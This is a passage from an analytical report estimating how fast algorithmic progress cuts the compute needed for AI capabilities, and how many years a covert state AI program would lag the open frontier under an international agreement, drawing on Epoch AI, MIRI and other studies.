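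Scher's data contain another reason to prefer a figure below 60. Most of the steepest lines cover about a year or less. For the three scores with more than two years of data, the compute needed falls by a factor of 9, 11 or 16 a year. All three lines begin with GPT-4, which scored 21.5. An earlier model trained with less compute may have reached the lower two scores without appearing in the dataset, in which case starting from GPT-4 would exaggerate the fall. The line for a score of 20, which gives the factor of 9, largely avoids this problem because GPT-4 scored only slightly higher.

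Scher expected the compute needed for a given capability to fall 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. To make the disagreement concrete, Scher and the critic both forecast how much less compute a developer would need by September 2026 to match a specific DeepSeek model from a year earlier. Scher expected 20 times less and the critic about 13. The critic thought this target would overstate true catch-up progress, but the two forecasts were far closer than one would expect from their original argument.

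### Epoch AI's newer estimates and work from 2026

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, came closer to measuring frontier progress. No single benchmark can compare weak old models with strong new ones, because the old ones fail nearly everything and the new ones pass nearly everything. So they combined 38 benchmarks into one scale and placed 179 models on it. They then assumed that a model's capability depends on its training compute and the quality of its methods:

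C = k × ln(F) + b

C is capability, F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with extra compute when methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained several sizes in each family with the same methods. Once k is known, b can be calculated for every other model. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing this by the average k of 0.168 gives a growth rate of 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about 6 each year.

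The main weakness is k, which is estimated from 12 models. Using only the Llama 2 family gives a rate of 4 times a year, and using only Llama 3.1 gives 20. The full range is from 1 (no progress) to 50. As a check, Ho, Denain and colleagues also tried a direct comparison much like Scher's and got a median of 10 times, with individual rates from 2 to 400. They considered this method less reliable. Scher replied that the direct comparison uses more models than the main method. That's fair, but more data doesn't help much when the rates span two orders of magnitude.

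In February 2026, Anson Ho reviewed all these results for Epoch AI and gave a best guess of 10 times a year, counting both pre-training and post-training, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. He stressed that the guess might change from day to day. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on a broad knowledge test, which implies a lower rate of 2 to 5 times a year. Ho also found it hard to believe that DeepSeek-V3's methods were about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, as 10 times a year would imply over the almost six years between their releases. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running list of its work on the subject, includes no newer estimate of the overall rate.

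In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) took a weighted average of four estimates in October and got an efficiency gain of 2.5 times a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. Tadepalli gave half the weight to the GPQA result from *The Price of Progress* because the aim was to learn how cheaply AI could do research once trained. The others were the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, a similar one for image recognition, and one of just 9 percent a year that counts only gains unrelated to scale. Without that last estimate, and with the relative weights of the others unchanged, the average would be about 3. Tadepalli also cites a rate of 3.6 times a year from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, who studied the length of tasks AI models can complete.

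Tadepalli's average is newer than Epoch AI's guess but uses data that are no newer. It leaves out Scher's estimate and the *Rosetta Stone* results. None of its inputs includes models from 2026, which matters if progress has sped up. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports many credible claims over the past year that AI is now accelerating algorithmic progress, but says it is hard to tell by how much.

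### Why the estimates differ

The gap exists partly because Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate covers only pre-training and measures how well models predict text, while the newer studies use benchmark scores, which also reflect post-training. According to figures collected by Epoch AI, early reasoning models alone raised scores on some science and mathematics benchmarks by as much as using about 10 times the compute would have. A single gain of that size greatly raises a rate measured over two years, but developers cannot count on finding another one every year.

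Public information about post-training compute is also scarce. Researchers often divide a score that includes the benefits of post-training by a compute figure that leaves post-training out. Scher thinks the omitted share was under 10 percent for most of the models he used, so it probably had little effect on his estimates, but the effect could be larger for a model with a lot of post-training, such as Grok 4.

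Distillation creates a similar problem. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of a larger model's performance with about 3 percent of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. Ho, Denain and colleagues therefore removed models known to be distilled, although developers often don't disclose distillation. Putting those models back changed the result only from a factor of 6 per year to a factor of 5.

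Scher argues against excluding distilled models at all, since followers in the real world will learn from whatever models exist. He is right about catch-up progress, but distillation does little to advance the frontier. It mainly reproduces an existing model's abilities with less compute, and the developer of the strongest model has no better one to learn from.

Reasoning models complicate the comparison because they shift some of the compute from training to use. They write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, which lets a model with less training reach a higher score. Scher counts the whole improvement as a saving in training compute. But in his comparison of the two Alibaba models, the newer one costs more to run because it uses many more words at about the same price per word. He considers this unimportant for dangerous uses, because the cost per task is usually small,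 and cites research in which AI produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. Running costs would matter much more to a covert program that wanted to run thousands of AI researchers around the clock.

Benchmarks may also overstate newer models' capabilities if developers train specifically for the tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that models did slightly better on benchmarks that leading developers advertise than on others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Such training probably isn't a large part of the explanation.

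### The rates in common units

The ranges in the table are not directly comparable. Some are confidence intervals, some are one person's judgment, and the *Rosetta Stone* ranges show the spread between different models or capability levels.

| Estimate | What stays fixed | Period | Times a year (range) | Halving time in months | Orders of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, NanoGPT | Error, model size and data | 2019–2026 | 1.6 | 18 | 0.20 |
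| Gundlach, with better data | Performance of a small model | 2019–2026 | 2.2 | 11 | 0.34 |
| Tadepalli, weighted average | Varies | 2012–2025 | 2.5 (1.5–7.5) | 9.0 | 0.40 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, first version | Error in predicting text | 2012–2023 | 2.7 (1.8–6.3) | 8.4 | 0.43 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, final version | Error in predicting text | 2012–2023 | 3.0 (1.5–64) | 7.5 | 0.48 |
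| Gundlach and colleagues, running costs | GPQA Diamond score | 2024–2025 | 3.2 (1.5–6.8) | 7.1 | 0.51 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, main method | Combined benchmark scale | 2023–2025 | 6 (1–50) | 4.6 | 0.78 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, direct comparison | Combined benchmark scale | 2023–2025 | 10 (2–400) | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | Capability, counting all training | Judgment, 2026 | 10 (2–50) | 3.6 | 1.0 |
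| MIRI, median | Score on a ten-benchmark index | 2023–2025 | 16 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| MIRI, Scher's expectation | Score on a ten-benchmark index | Forecast for the next year | 20 (2–200) | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| MIRI, weighted average | Score on a ten-benchmark index | 2023–2025 | 60 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

In the middle of the table's range, better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 each year. That is equivalent to increasing compute by 0.48 orders of magnitude a year, slightly more than the 0.41 by which the world's stock of AI compute has been growing. A covert program that renews its chips within a fixed power budget gains only about 0.15 orders of magnitude a year from hardware, so it would depend on better methods for most of its progress.

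### Which rate suits a covert program

The right rate depends on what the program can take from the frontier. If the frontier is still moving and the program can read new research, query the leading models and train on their output, its position is much like that of the companies in Scher's data, and a catch-up rate is appropriate. A reasonable central figure is a reduction of about 10 times a year in the compute needed. This is Epoch AI's best guess and is close to the rates in Scher's data that are based on more than two years of evidence.

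A rate of 3 to 6 times a year fits better if the program can read the research but cannot distill the leading models, perhaps because their developers restrict access or because heavy use would attract attention. The same range suits the frontier's own progress, since the leaders have no stronger model to distill either. Both uses assume that the improvements work as well with little compute as with a lot.

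Once an agreement stops the frontier, the catch-up rate may continue for a while. A covert program could still use the strongest existing models as teachers if it had copied them or could still query them, and it would know that their capabilities were possible. As in Gan's model, though, these advantages shrink as the gap closes. Extrapolating the fastest rates over many years is also risky. At 16 times a year, the compute requirement would fall about a millionfold in five years, and no study has observed anything close to that.

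A program that had to rely on its own research would probably cut the compute needed for a given capability by less than a factor of 3 a year. Thousands of researchers produced that rate, and they published much of their work and had rapidly growing amounts of compute for experiments. A small secret group would have none of these advantages. The closest comparison is the NanoGPT competition, where the rate was 1.6 to 2.2 times a year, but even that competition was open, and each contestant could build on the previous record.

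## Would those gains reach a program with little compute?

Researchers measured most of these rates in a field whose compute was growing several-fold a year. A covert program might gain less from a better method, because some methods save much compute only in large training runs. It would also have less compute for the experiments that lead to new methods, so it would depend heavily on methods it could copy.

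### Why transformers gain from scale

Some methods cut the compute needed by the same factor in small and large training runs, while others, called scale-dependent improvements, give a large gain only when a developer uses much compute. The main example is the switch from LSTMs to transformers. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a text one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. A transformer compares each word directly with the words before it and can process all the words at once. In very small models, these comparisons may use more compute than their benefit justifies, but a transformer makes better use of additional compute.

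*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measured the difference. The researchers trained LSTMs and transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters on the same web text, then fitted a curve to the best results at each amount of compute:

L = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

This scaling law is simpler than the one in the previous section. It uses training compute (C) in place of parameters and data, and has an irreducible error of 1.9. The exponent α, which determines how quickly the error falls as compute grows, was 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs.

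Setting the two errors equal shows how many times more compute an LSTM needs than a transformer. This ratio grows in proportion to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute, so it roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in C. On the fitted curves, the ratio is 7.9 at about 10^16 FLOP, 29 at about 10^18, and 77 at the scale of large training runs in 2017.

### How much past progress depended on scale

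The researchers also tested smaller changes by removing them one at a time from a modern transformer, including newer optimizers (the procedures that adjust a model's parameters) and newer ways to encode word order. Most cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings, including the one from replacing the LSTM, gives a predicted total of 21.7 times, but the actual total was only 7.9 times. Several changes apparently fix the same problem, so a developer who has adopted one gains less from the next.

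A transformer without most of the refinements made since 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one, so those refinements do not become much more valuable with scale. The paper identifies another change that does gain value with scale, a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. Developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text, and this mistake wasted more compute as training runs grew.

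By extrapolation, all the changes since 2012 were worth a 3,360-fold increase in compute for a large 2023 training run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The transformer accounts for a factor of 352 and the better division of compute for a factor of 3.7. Together they make up 3.1 of the 3.5 orders of magnitude, or 88 percent. A summary of the paper's first version, MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, gives 91 percent at a larger scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only about 20-fold, less than hardware would have gained over ten years under Moore's law.

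Anson Ho points out in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the LSTM experiments stayed below 10^17 FLOP, so the large-scale results are extrapolated across at least five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the two exponents were up to 25 percent smaller or larger, the total gain could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860 times, but the two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of it.

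The list of methods is also incomplete. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* named many untested methods, including Muon, a newer optimizer that the commenter thought gave a twofold gain. One of the researchers replied that the study stops in the first half of 2023. The study also includes no experiments on better training data. Better data might help a small developer as much as a large one, but nobody has measured this well.

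In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues ran a similar test on two small transformers, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They added three methods they expected to help at any scale: layer normalization, which keeps the network's internal values within a steady range; rotary embeddings, which encode word order; and FlashAttention, a faster way to run the transformer's comparisons. Together, the three methods reduced the compute needed for the smaller model by a factor of 3.5. This is a total gain, not a yearly rate, but it shows that a developer with very little compute can still benefit from better methods.

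But in the larger model, the same three methods reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 1.8, so the label "compute-independent" may be too simple. Two other methods, which shorten or simplify the transformer's comparisons, reduced the smaller model's efficiency and had little effect on the larger one's. Sanderson and colleagues had expected this pattern from methods that depend on scale. But they tested only two sizes and stopped training long before the models had finished improving, so the results are weak evidence about much larger models.

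### A doubling time of 13 months

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the first version of *On the Origin* to estimate that, for developers whose training runs kept growing, better methods between 2017 and 2025 were equivalent to 21,400 times as much compute. That is a doubling about every 7 months, close to the 8 months that Ho and colleagues found in 2024. For a developer who stayed at 10^18 FLOP throughout, better methods would have been equivalent to only 155 times as much compute, a doubling about every 13 months.

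Almost all of the slower progress also comes from the transformer. Without another change of that size, the doubling time at 10^18 FLOP would be much longer than 13 months. The calculation also assumes that mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parameters for each word, save a constant factor of 2. Forethought cites two studies that found savings of a factor of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and a factor of 20 at 10^20 FLOP. Their estimates differ, but in both studies the saving grows with compute, so the gap between large and small developers may be wider than calculated.

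Ho and colleagues warned against applying their estimate directly to models trained with little compute. But a budget that is small by the standards of the 2029 frontier may still be much larger than the compute used in the experiments behind these results.

### Small only beside the frontier

One H100 at 40 percent utilization performs 10^18 FLOP in about 40 minutes. A covert program with 500,000 H100e would do the same in five milliseconds. In a hundred days it could perform 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP, more than 100,000 times the compute at which *On the Origin* estimates a 3,360-fold gain. The program would get the full benefit of transformers and every other method that worked at the frontier's scale in 2025, so the 13-month doubling time does not apply to it.

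Recent models with published weights give a more relevant test. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese company Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, which it released in January 2026. On an index that combines many benchmarks, the model scores slightly higher than Grok 4, which xAI released six months earlier and trained with almost 90 times as much compute. A covert program with 500,000 H100e could repeat Kimi's training run in about eight hours, and one with 10,000 could do it in 17 days.

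Part of that 90-fold difference probably reflects xAI's inefficient methods, and Moonshot may have trained its model on the output of stronger ones. Even so, modern methods clearly work with less than a hundredth of the compute that such a program could use. One of these methods is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which has driven much of the recent progress in reasoning. Forethought thinks this technique depends on scale, because a model must solve some problems before training can reinforce its successes, but it found no conclusive evidence. DeepSeek-R1 reasons well after about 4 × 10^24 FLOP of training, so even a modest covert program could reach any minimum scale the technique requires.

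A program with plenty of compute in absolute terms could still gain less than the frontier from the next scale-dependent improvement. Suppose a new architecture's advantage grew with compute as the transformer's did, by a factor of 10^0.28 for every tenfold increase in compute. A developer with 40 times as much compute as the covert program would then gain about 2.8 times as much from it. That is a real handicap, but it occurs only once per discovery. If such a discovery came every ten years, the program would lose about 0.05 orders of magnitude a year, a tenth of the annual progress at a rate of 3 times a year.

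The highest rates in the previous section also need a smaller discount for scale than the historical ones. In MIRI's data, developers made the rapid progress while moving to smaller training runs, so scale cannot explain it. The historical estimates combine better methods with a steady increase in compute, so scale could explain more of the progress they measure.

### Finding new methods with few chips

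A program that cannot copy a method has to discover it, which takes experiments. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, cataloged 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used to pre-train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the compute for all the experiments reported in the original paper and calculated the speed of the hardware.

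Many of the innovations took little compute. The inventors of the transformer used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. One H100 could do the same work in a little over a day. Nine of the 36 innovations required almost no training because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics, though some of these needed many chips for a short test. A cap equal to GPT-2's training compute would have allowed about half of the innovations, as would a cap of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

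The count includes only experiments that appeared in the final papers, so it misses failed attempts and later tests at a larger scale. It also excludes post-training and the unpublished work of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Because it gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer, half the innovations might amount to much more or much less than half the progress. However, researchers under a cap would probably use their compute more carefully and stop unpromising experiments sooner.

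The experiments have also been growing. Among innovations that needed more than negligible compute, the total compute used rose about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware used rose about 2.1-fold. If both trends continue to 2028, the typical innovation will need around 1,000 H100s running for about a month at 40 percent utilization, or around 10^24 FLOP in total. A covert program with 500,000 H100e could run 500 such projects at once. If its stock stayed the same and the hardware needed per project kept growing 2.1-fold a year, it could run only about 11 at once five years later.

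Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give growth in compute a much more important role. They borrow a standard economic model of how research produces ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the factor by which better algorithms multiply training compute, and E is the compute available for experiments. λ measures how much extra experiments speed up research, and β measures how much harder improvements become to find as methods get better. If E grows at a steady rate, A's growth rate settles at λ/β times that rate.

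Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. In the simplest version of their model, this means that algorithms improve almost as fast as experimental compute grows. They measure capability by the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and in this version halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of capability. When they include human researchers' work, halving compute growth slows capability growth by about 45 percent instead of 50 percent.

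A covert program that renewed its chips within a fixed power budget would add about 0.15 orders of magnitude of compute a year. In the simplest version of the model, its own algorithms would eventually improve by about 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or 1.4 times. With a fixed stock of chips, they would keep improving, but more slowly each year. Suppose progress starts at 3.5 times a year, the rate Whitfill and colleagues estimate for recent models, and doubling experimental compute doubles the speed of research (λ = 1). In the five years after compute stops growing, research would improve algorithms about 7 times, compared with more than 500 times at the original rate. With λ = 0.5, the gain would be about 16 times. A covert program working alone would start more slowly because it would have a small fraction of the frontier's experimental compute.

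### Where the two accounts conflict

Almost all of the 36 innovations in Barnett's catalog would have been possible with the hardware of a large covert program, so the catalog gives little reason to expect a slowdown soon. But in this model, progress on a fixed stock of chips gets slower and slower, however large the stock is.

The disagreement depends on why experiments have been growing, and Barnett's trend fits two explanations. Researchers may have already found most of the improvements that take little compute to find, so they need more compute each year to keep up the same pace, as the model assumes. Or they may have run larger experiments mainly because they had more chips, in which case a program with a fixed stock of chips could do well with smaller experiments.

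Whitfill and colleagues have not directly tested how experiments lead to better algorithms, which is the part of their model that matters here. They compared models of different sizes in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and found that the length of tasks a model can complete rises fairly steadily with training compute, but this supports only their assumption about training. Compute, research staff and algorithmic progress have all grown together, so it is hard to tell from historical data which mattered most. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that AI researchers cannot make up for a shortage of compute.

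Small experiments may also mislead researchers about which methods are good. A team that tested only Sanderson and colleagues' smaller model would have rejected two methods that did no harm in the larger one. Henry Josephson, one of their co-authors, argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that developers needed a lot of compute to develop and validate the most important advances. Tom Davidson, who studies the economics of AI research, has objected that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few organizations can run tests at the frontier's scale. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s.

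This reply favors a large covert program, which could run a thousand experiments at once with 500 H100e each. At first, the number of good researchers and the secrecy around their work would probably limit the program more than the size of its experiments. Over several years, a fixed stock of chips would matter more. Barnett is therefore probably the better guide to the program's early research, while the model of Whitfill and colleagues gives good reason not to project the early pace far into the future.

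### How much a program could copy

Copying a method takes fewer resources than discovering it, but some methods are easier to copy than others. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to separate methods that spread across the industry from advantages that stay with one company. They used the training compute, release period and developer of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to explain the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

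Industry-wide progress between the first and last periods had the same effect as multiplying compute by 7.5. The midpoints of those periods are about 20 months apart, so the rate was roughly 3.5 times a year. Among the ten major developers, the gain was only about 2.2 times over the same interval and was not statistically distinguishable from no gain. Smaller developers may have been catching up by adopting methods that the large ones already had.

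Companies also differed widely in how well their models performed with the same compute. Microsoft's models performed as though they had about 60 times as much compute as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's as though they had 2.3 times as much. Mertens and colleagues also looked at the smallest models from major developers that could reach a modest score. The compute needed to reach that score fell 50-fold over the period, and industry-wide progress and company-specific advantages contributed about equally.

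The company-specific half is a rough upper limit on what secrecy could withhold, because it includes high-quality data, good engineering and the use of larger models to train smaller ones, some of which outsiders can reproduce. The figure may also be inaccurate for closed models, because outsiders estimated the compute for many of them. The study excludes reasoning models.

Secret methods also leak, or other developers find they can do without them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one.

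Followers still have to run some experiments. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, even though they can read published research and study their rivals' models. Epoch AI thinks that training on a frontier model's output can cut the compute needed several-fold, but probably not enough to make up for a tenfold shortage across a broad range of abilities.

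Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Chinese developers had less compute, so American developers' secrecy probably explains only part of that lag. But unlike a covert program, the Chinese developers did not have to hide their work.

Getting methods late does less damage than never getting them. If every secret method reaches the program seven months late, and methods improve by a factor of 3 to 10 each year, the program stays behind by a factor of about 2 to 4 in algorithms but improves as fast as everyone else. If some methods never reach it, the gap grows every year.

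### Discounts for three regimes

The following discounts are judgements rather than measurements. They apply to a starting rate of 3 times a year for a program that cannot train on the output of leading models, and 10 times a year for one that can. Each discount is taken from the yearly rate in orders of magnitude, so a 40 percent discount on 3 times a year (0.48 orders of magnitude) leaves 0.29, or about 1.9 times a year.

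| What happens to new methods | Discount (plausible range) | What remains of 3 times a year | What remains of 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers publish them | 20% (0–35%) | 2.4 times | 6.3 times |
| Companies keep many of them secret | 40% (20–65%) | 1.9 times | 4.0 times |
| An agreement restricts research | 80% (60–95%) | 1.2 times | 1.6 times |

Under Plan A, declared developers publish their research, so a covert program could read almost everything. The 20 percent discount is there because some methods work better at the frontier's scale and the program would have to adapt others to its own hardware. Scale alone would probably justify a smaller discount while the frontier has only 40 times as much compute as the program.

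The **secret methods** case is closest to the situation today. Suppose half of all progress comes from company-specific advantages, as Mertens and colleagues found for small models, and half of that eventually reaches the program through leaks, imitation or theft. The program then receives three quarters of all progress, which the same 20 percent discount for scale and adaptation reduces to 60 percent. A government with good spies might do better, while a program that rarely risked contact with outsiders could do worse.

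If the research restrictions in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues worked, the program would have few new methods to copy and would depend mainly on its own discoveries. With an 80 percent discount, it would progress by 1.2 to 1.6 times a year. The model of Whitfill and colleagues implies a similar rate, around 1.4, for a program whose chips slowly improve, and the NanoGPT competition progressed at 1.6, excluding gains from better data. The program could also make a larger one-time gain by applying older methods it had not yet adopted, or by stealing methods that companies had kept secret before the agreement.

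The discount for published methods would need to rise if the gap in compute became very large. Forethought notes that *AI 2040* describes training runs of 10^32 FLOP by 2035, nearly 60,000 times the compute a program with 500,000 H100e could use in a hundred days. With a gap that large, a new architecture that scaled like the transformer would be worth about 20 times more to the declared developers than to the covert program.

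## How many years behind would it be while the frontier keeps moving?

A covert program's calendar lag is the gap between it and the open frontier, divided by the speed at which the frontier has been moving. With everything in orders of magnitude, that is:

lag = (log10 R + a × d) / (c + a)

- R is the frontier's compute divided by the covert program's. The logarithm counts the factors of ten, so a ratio of 100 is a gap of 2.
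- c is the yearly growth of the frontier's compute.
- a is the yearly improvement in the frontier's algorithms.
- d is the delay, in years, before a new method reaches the covert program. The program works with methods that are d years old, which widens the gap by a × d.

In Plan A's scenario, the world has 400 times as much AI compute as a covert program with 500,000 H100e, a gap of 2.6 orders of magnitude. If the frontier's compute grows fivefold a year (0.7 orders of magnitude) and its algorithms improve threefold (0.48), its effective compute grows about 15-fold a year (1.18). The program is then 2.6 / 1.18 = 2.2 years behind. If new methods take a year to reach the program, the gap grows by another 0.48, to 3.08 orders of magnitude, and the lag grows to 2.6 years.

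A one-year delay adds only five months because it holds back the program's algorithms but not its hardware. The formula is a weighted average of two lags. If algorithms did not improve, the program would be 3.7 years behind (2.6 / 0.7). If it had as much compute as the frontier, it would be d years behind. The first lag is weighted by the share of the frontier's progress that comes from compute (59 percent), and the second by the share that comes from algorithms (41 percent).

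The delay is unlikely to be zero even when developers publish everything. Epoch AI points out that a follower who understood a rival's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. That adds about five weeks to the lag.

Against the largest single developer, with perhaps 40 times the program's compute, the lag is 1.4 years.

### Which inputs matter most

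As of November 2026, Epoch AI still estimated that frontier training compute was growing fivefold a year. Company spending supports this estimate. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If each dollar buys about 49 percent more computing power every year, Anthropic's compute is growing roughly 6-fold a year and OpenAI's 4.5-fold.

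The right half of the table uses 2.5-fold growth, the current rate for quarterly chip sales, in case the leaders' growth slows to that pace. All lags are in years and assume the covert program gets new methods without delay.

| Frontier's compute ÷ program's | Compute 5× a year, algorithms 3× | Compute 5×, algorithms 10× | Compute 5×, algorithms 60× | Compute 2.5×, algorithms 3× | Compute 2.5×, algorithms 10× | Compute 2.5×, algorithms 60× |
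|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 400 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 1.8 |

The lag is not very sensitive to the ratio. Halving the program's compute adds only three months at the rates in the first column, and a thousandfold change in the ratio makes the lag four times as long. This helps because nobody knows how much compute a government could hide.

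A slower frontier puts the covert program more years behind, because the frontier took longer to cover the same gap in compute.

The formula should use the rate at which the leaders' own algorithms improve, which is probably 3 to 6 times a year. The higher rates in the table are catch-up rates. At 3 to 6 times a year, a ratio of 40 gives a lag of 1.1 to 1.4 years, and a ratio of 400 gives 1.8 to 2.2 years.

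### If the hidden stock stops growing

The table gives the lag at one moment. The lag stays constant only if the program's compute grows as fast as the frontier's, which would mean increasing its hidden compute fivefold every year. If its compute stays fixed, the gap widens by c each year and the lag grows by c / (c + a), or about 0.6 years. The program still improves, making about as much progress each year as the frontier makes in five months.

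The next table starts from a ratio of 400 and uses the same growth rates as the original example.

| Covert program | Lag at start (years) | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute grows as fast as the frontier's | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Chips renewed within a fixed power budget | 2.2 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| Fixed stock of chips | 2.2 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| Fixed stock, and 40 percent of algorithmic progress never arrives | 2.2 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 6.0 |

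The last row uses the earlier discount for a world in which companies keep many methods secret.

A covert program with a fixed stock of chips falls behind more slowly when algorithms improve faster. If algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, its lag grows by 0.4 years annually. The lag still grows because the program gains only from better algorithms, while the frontier also gains from more computing power.

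### Fewer years behind, but the same ratio

Better algorithms would seem to help a program that is short of chips, and in calendar terms they do. At a ratio of 400, the lag falls from 2.2 years to about one year as algorithmic progress rises from 3 to 60 times a year. (This assumes that methods reach the program reasonably soon. If they took longer than 3.7 years, faster progress would increase the lag.)

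But the frontier still has 400 times as much effective compute. The lag is shorter only because the frontier's effective compute grows 300-fold in a year at the faster rate, compared with 15-fold at the slower rate. A program one year behind at the faster rate is as badly outmatched as one 2.2 years behind at the slower rate.

This is the access effect and the performance effect acting together. Pilz and colleagues point out that by the time a small developer can train a model with a dangerous capability, the largest investors may have found a more dangerous one. They adapted the two effects from Tucker and colleagues' *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied them to the amount of training data a model needs.

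The basic argument holds every developer's investment constant, but the leaders have been spending more and more. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on training GPT-3 in 2020 and up to $100 million on GPT-4. Rising spending widens the gap, just as fivefold growth widens it for a covert program with a fixed stock. Some large companies also design their own chips, which they can use earlier and more cheaply than outsiders can.

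The leaders' advantage stops mattering when extra performance has no use. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a voice-controlled device that responds to a fixed set of commands. Once it recognizes those reliably, a model that also understands rare words is no more useful. Help with one weapon may be similar, since the model only has to be good enough for that job.

Specialized models can also be dangerous even when trained with very little compute. According to Pilz and colleagues, the protein predictor AlphaFold took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, and they think similar tools could play a crucial role in developing biological weapons. One H100 at 40 percent utilization performs that many operations in about three days, so secrecy would put a program at almost no compute disadvantage in training such a model.

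In a direct contest, even a small lead can be valuable. A trading firm with slightly faster software can take most of the profit from a price difference. A leader may also keep an advantage after performance has stopped improving, because it can run more copies of its models. The extra copies could help it find and fix software flaws before a covert program exploits them.

### How developers with less compute keep up

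The ratio would matter less if some improvements helped followers but not leaders. Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI, *Keeping up with the GPTs*, looks for such improvements among companies with about a tenth of the frontier's compute. These companies can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or learn from the leaders' models.

Ho doubts that a shortage of compute makes a company more inventive on balance. A shortage does encourage researchers to try risky ideas that might save a lot of compute, and DeepSeek has produced several good ones. A large developer has more to lose if a huge training run fails, so it may stick to proven methods. But large developers can run more experiments and pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Most of the important ideas behind today's language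 models came from Google and OpenAI.

Copying saves followers from doing the research themselves, but leaders can copy too, especially when a follower publishes its model. Researchers also move both ways between leaders and followers. A covert program would presumably publish nothing, so the leaders would learn nothing from it. This would help its relative position only if it discovered something the leaders had not.

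Training on a leading model's output favors followers much more clearly. DeepSeek's R1, which activates 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), scored 71.5 percent on GPQA Diamond. Versions of Alibaba's Qwen trained on R1's output scored 62.1 percent with 32 billion parameters and 33.8 percent with 1.5 billion, so a similar-sized model keeps much of the ability but a tiny one does not. Only around 4 billion tokens are needed to distill R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from its use of Anthropic's Claude.

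The overall saving is hard to measure. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training text, but distillation was only one of the techniques its developers used. The R1 experiments imply a saving of more than a hundredfold on a mathematics test, but only several-fold on GPQA Diamond. Ho therefore cautiously guesses that the overall saving is several-fold.

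In the formula, distillation is best treated as a reduction in the gap. If distillation saves the program a factor of 3 on each new model it trains, a ratio of 400 acts like a ratio of 133, and the lag falls from 2.2 years to 1.8. At a ratio of 40, the lag falls from 1.4 years to just under one.

### Measured lags

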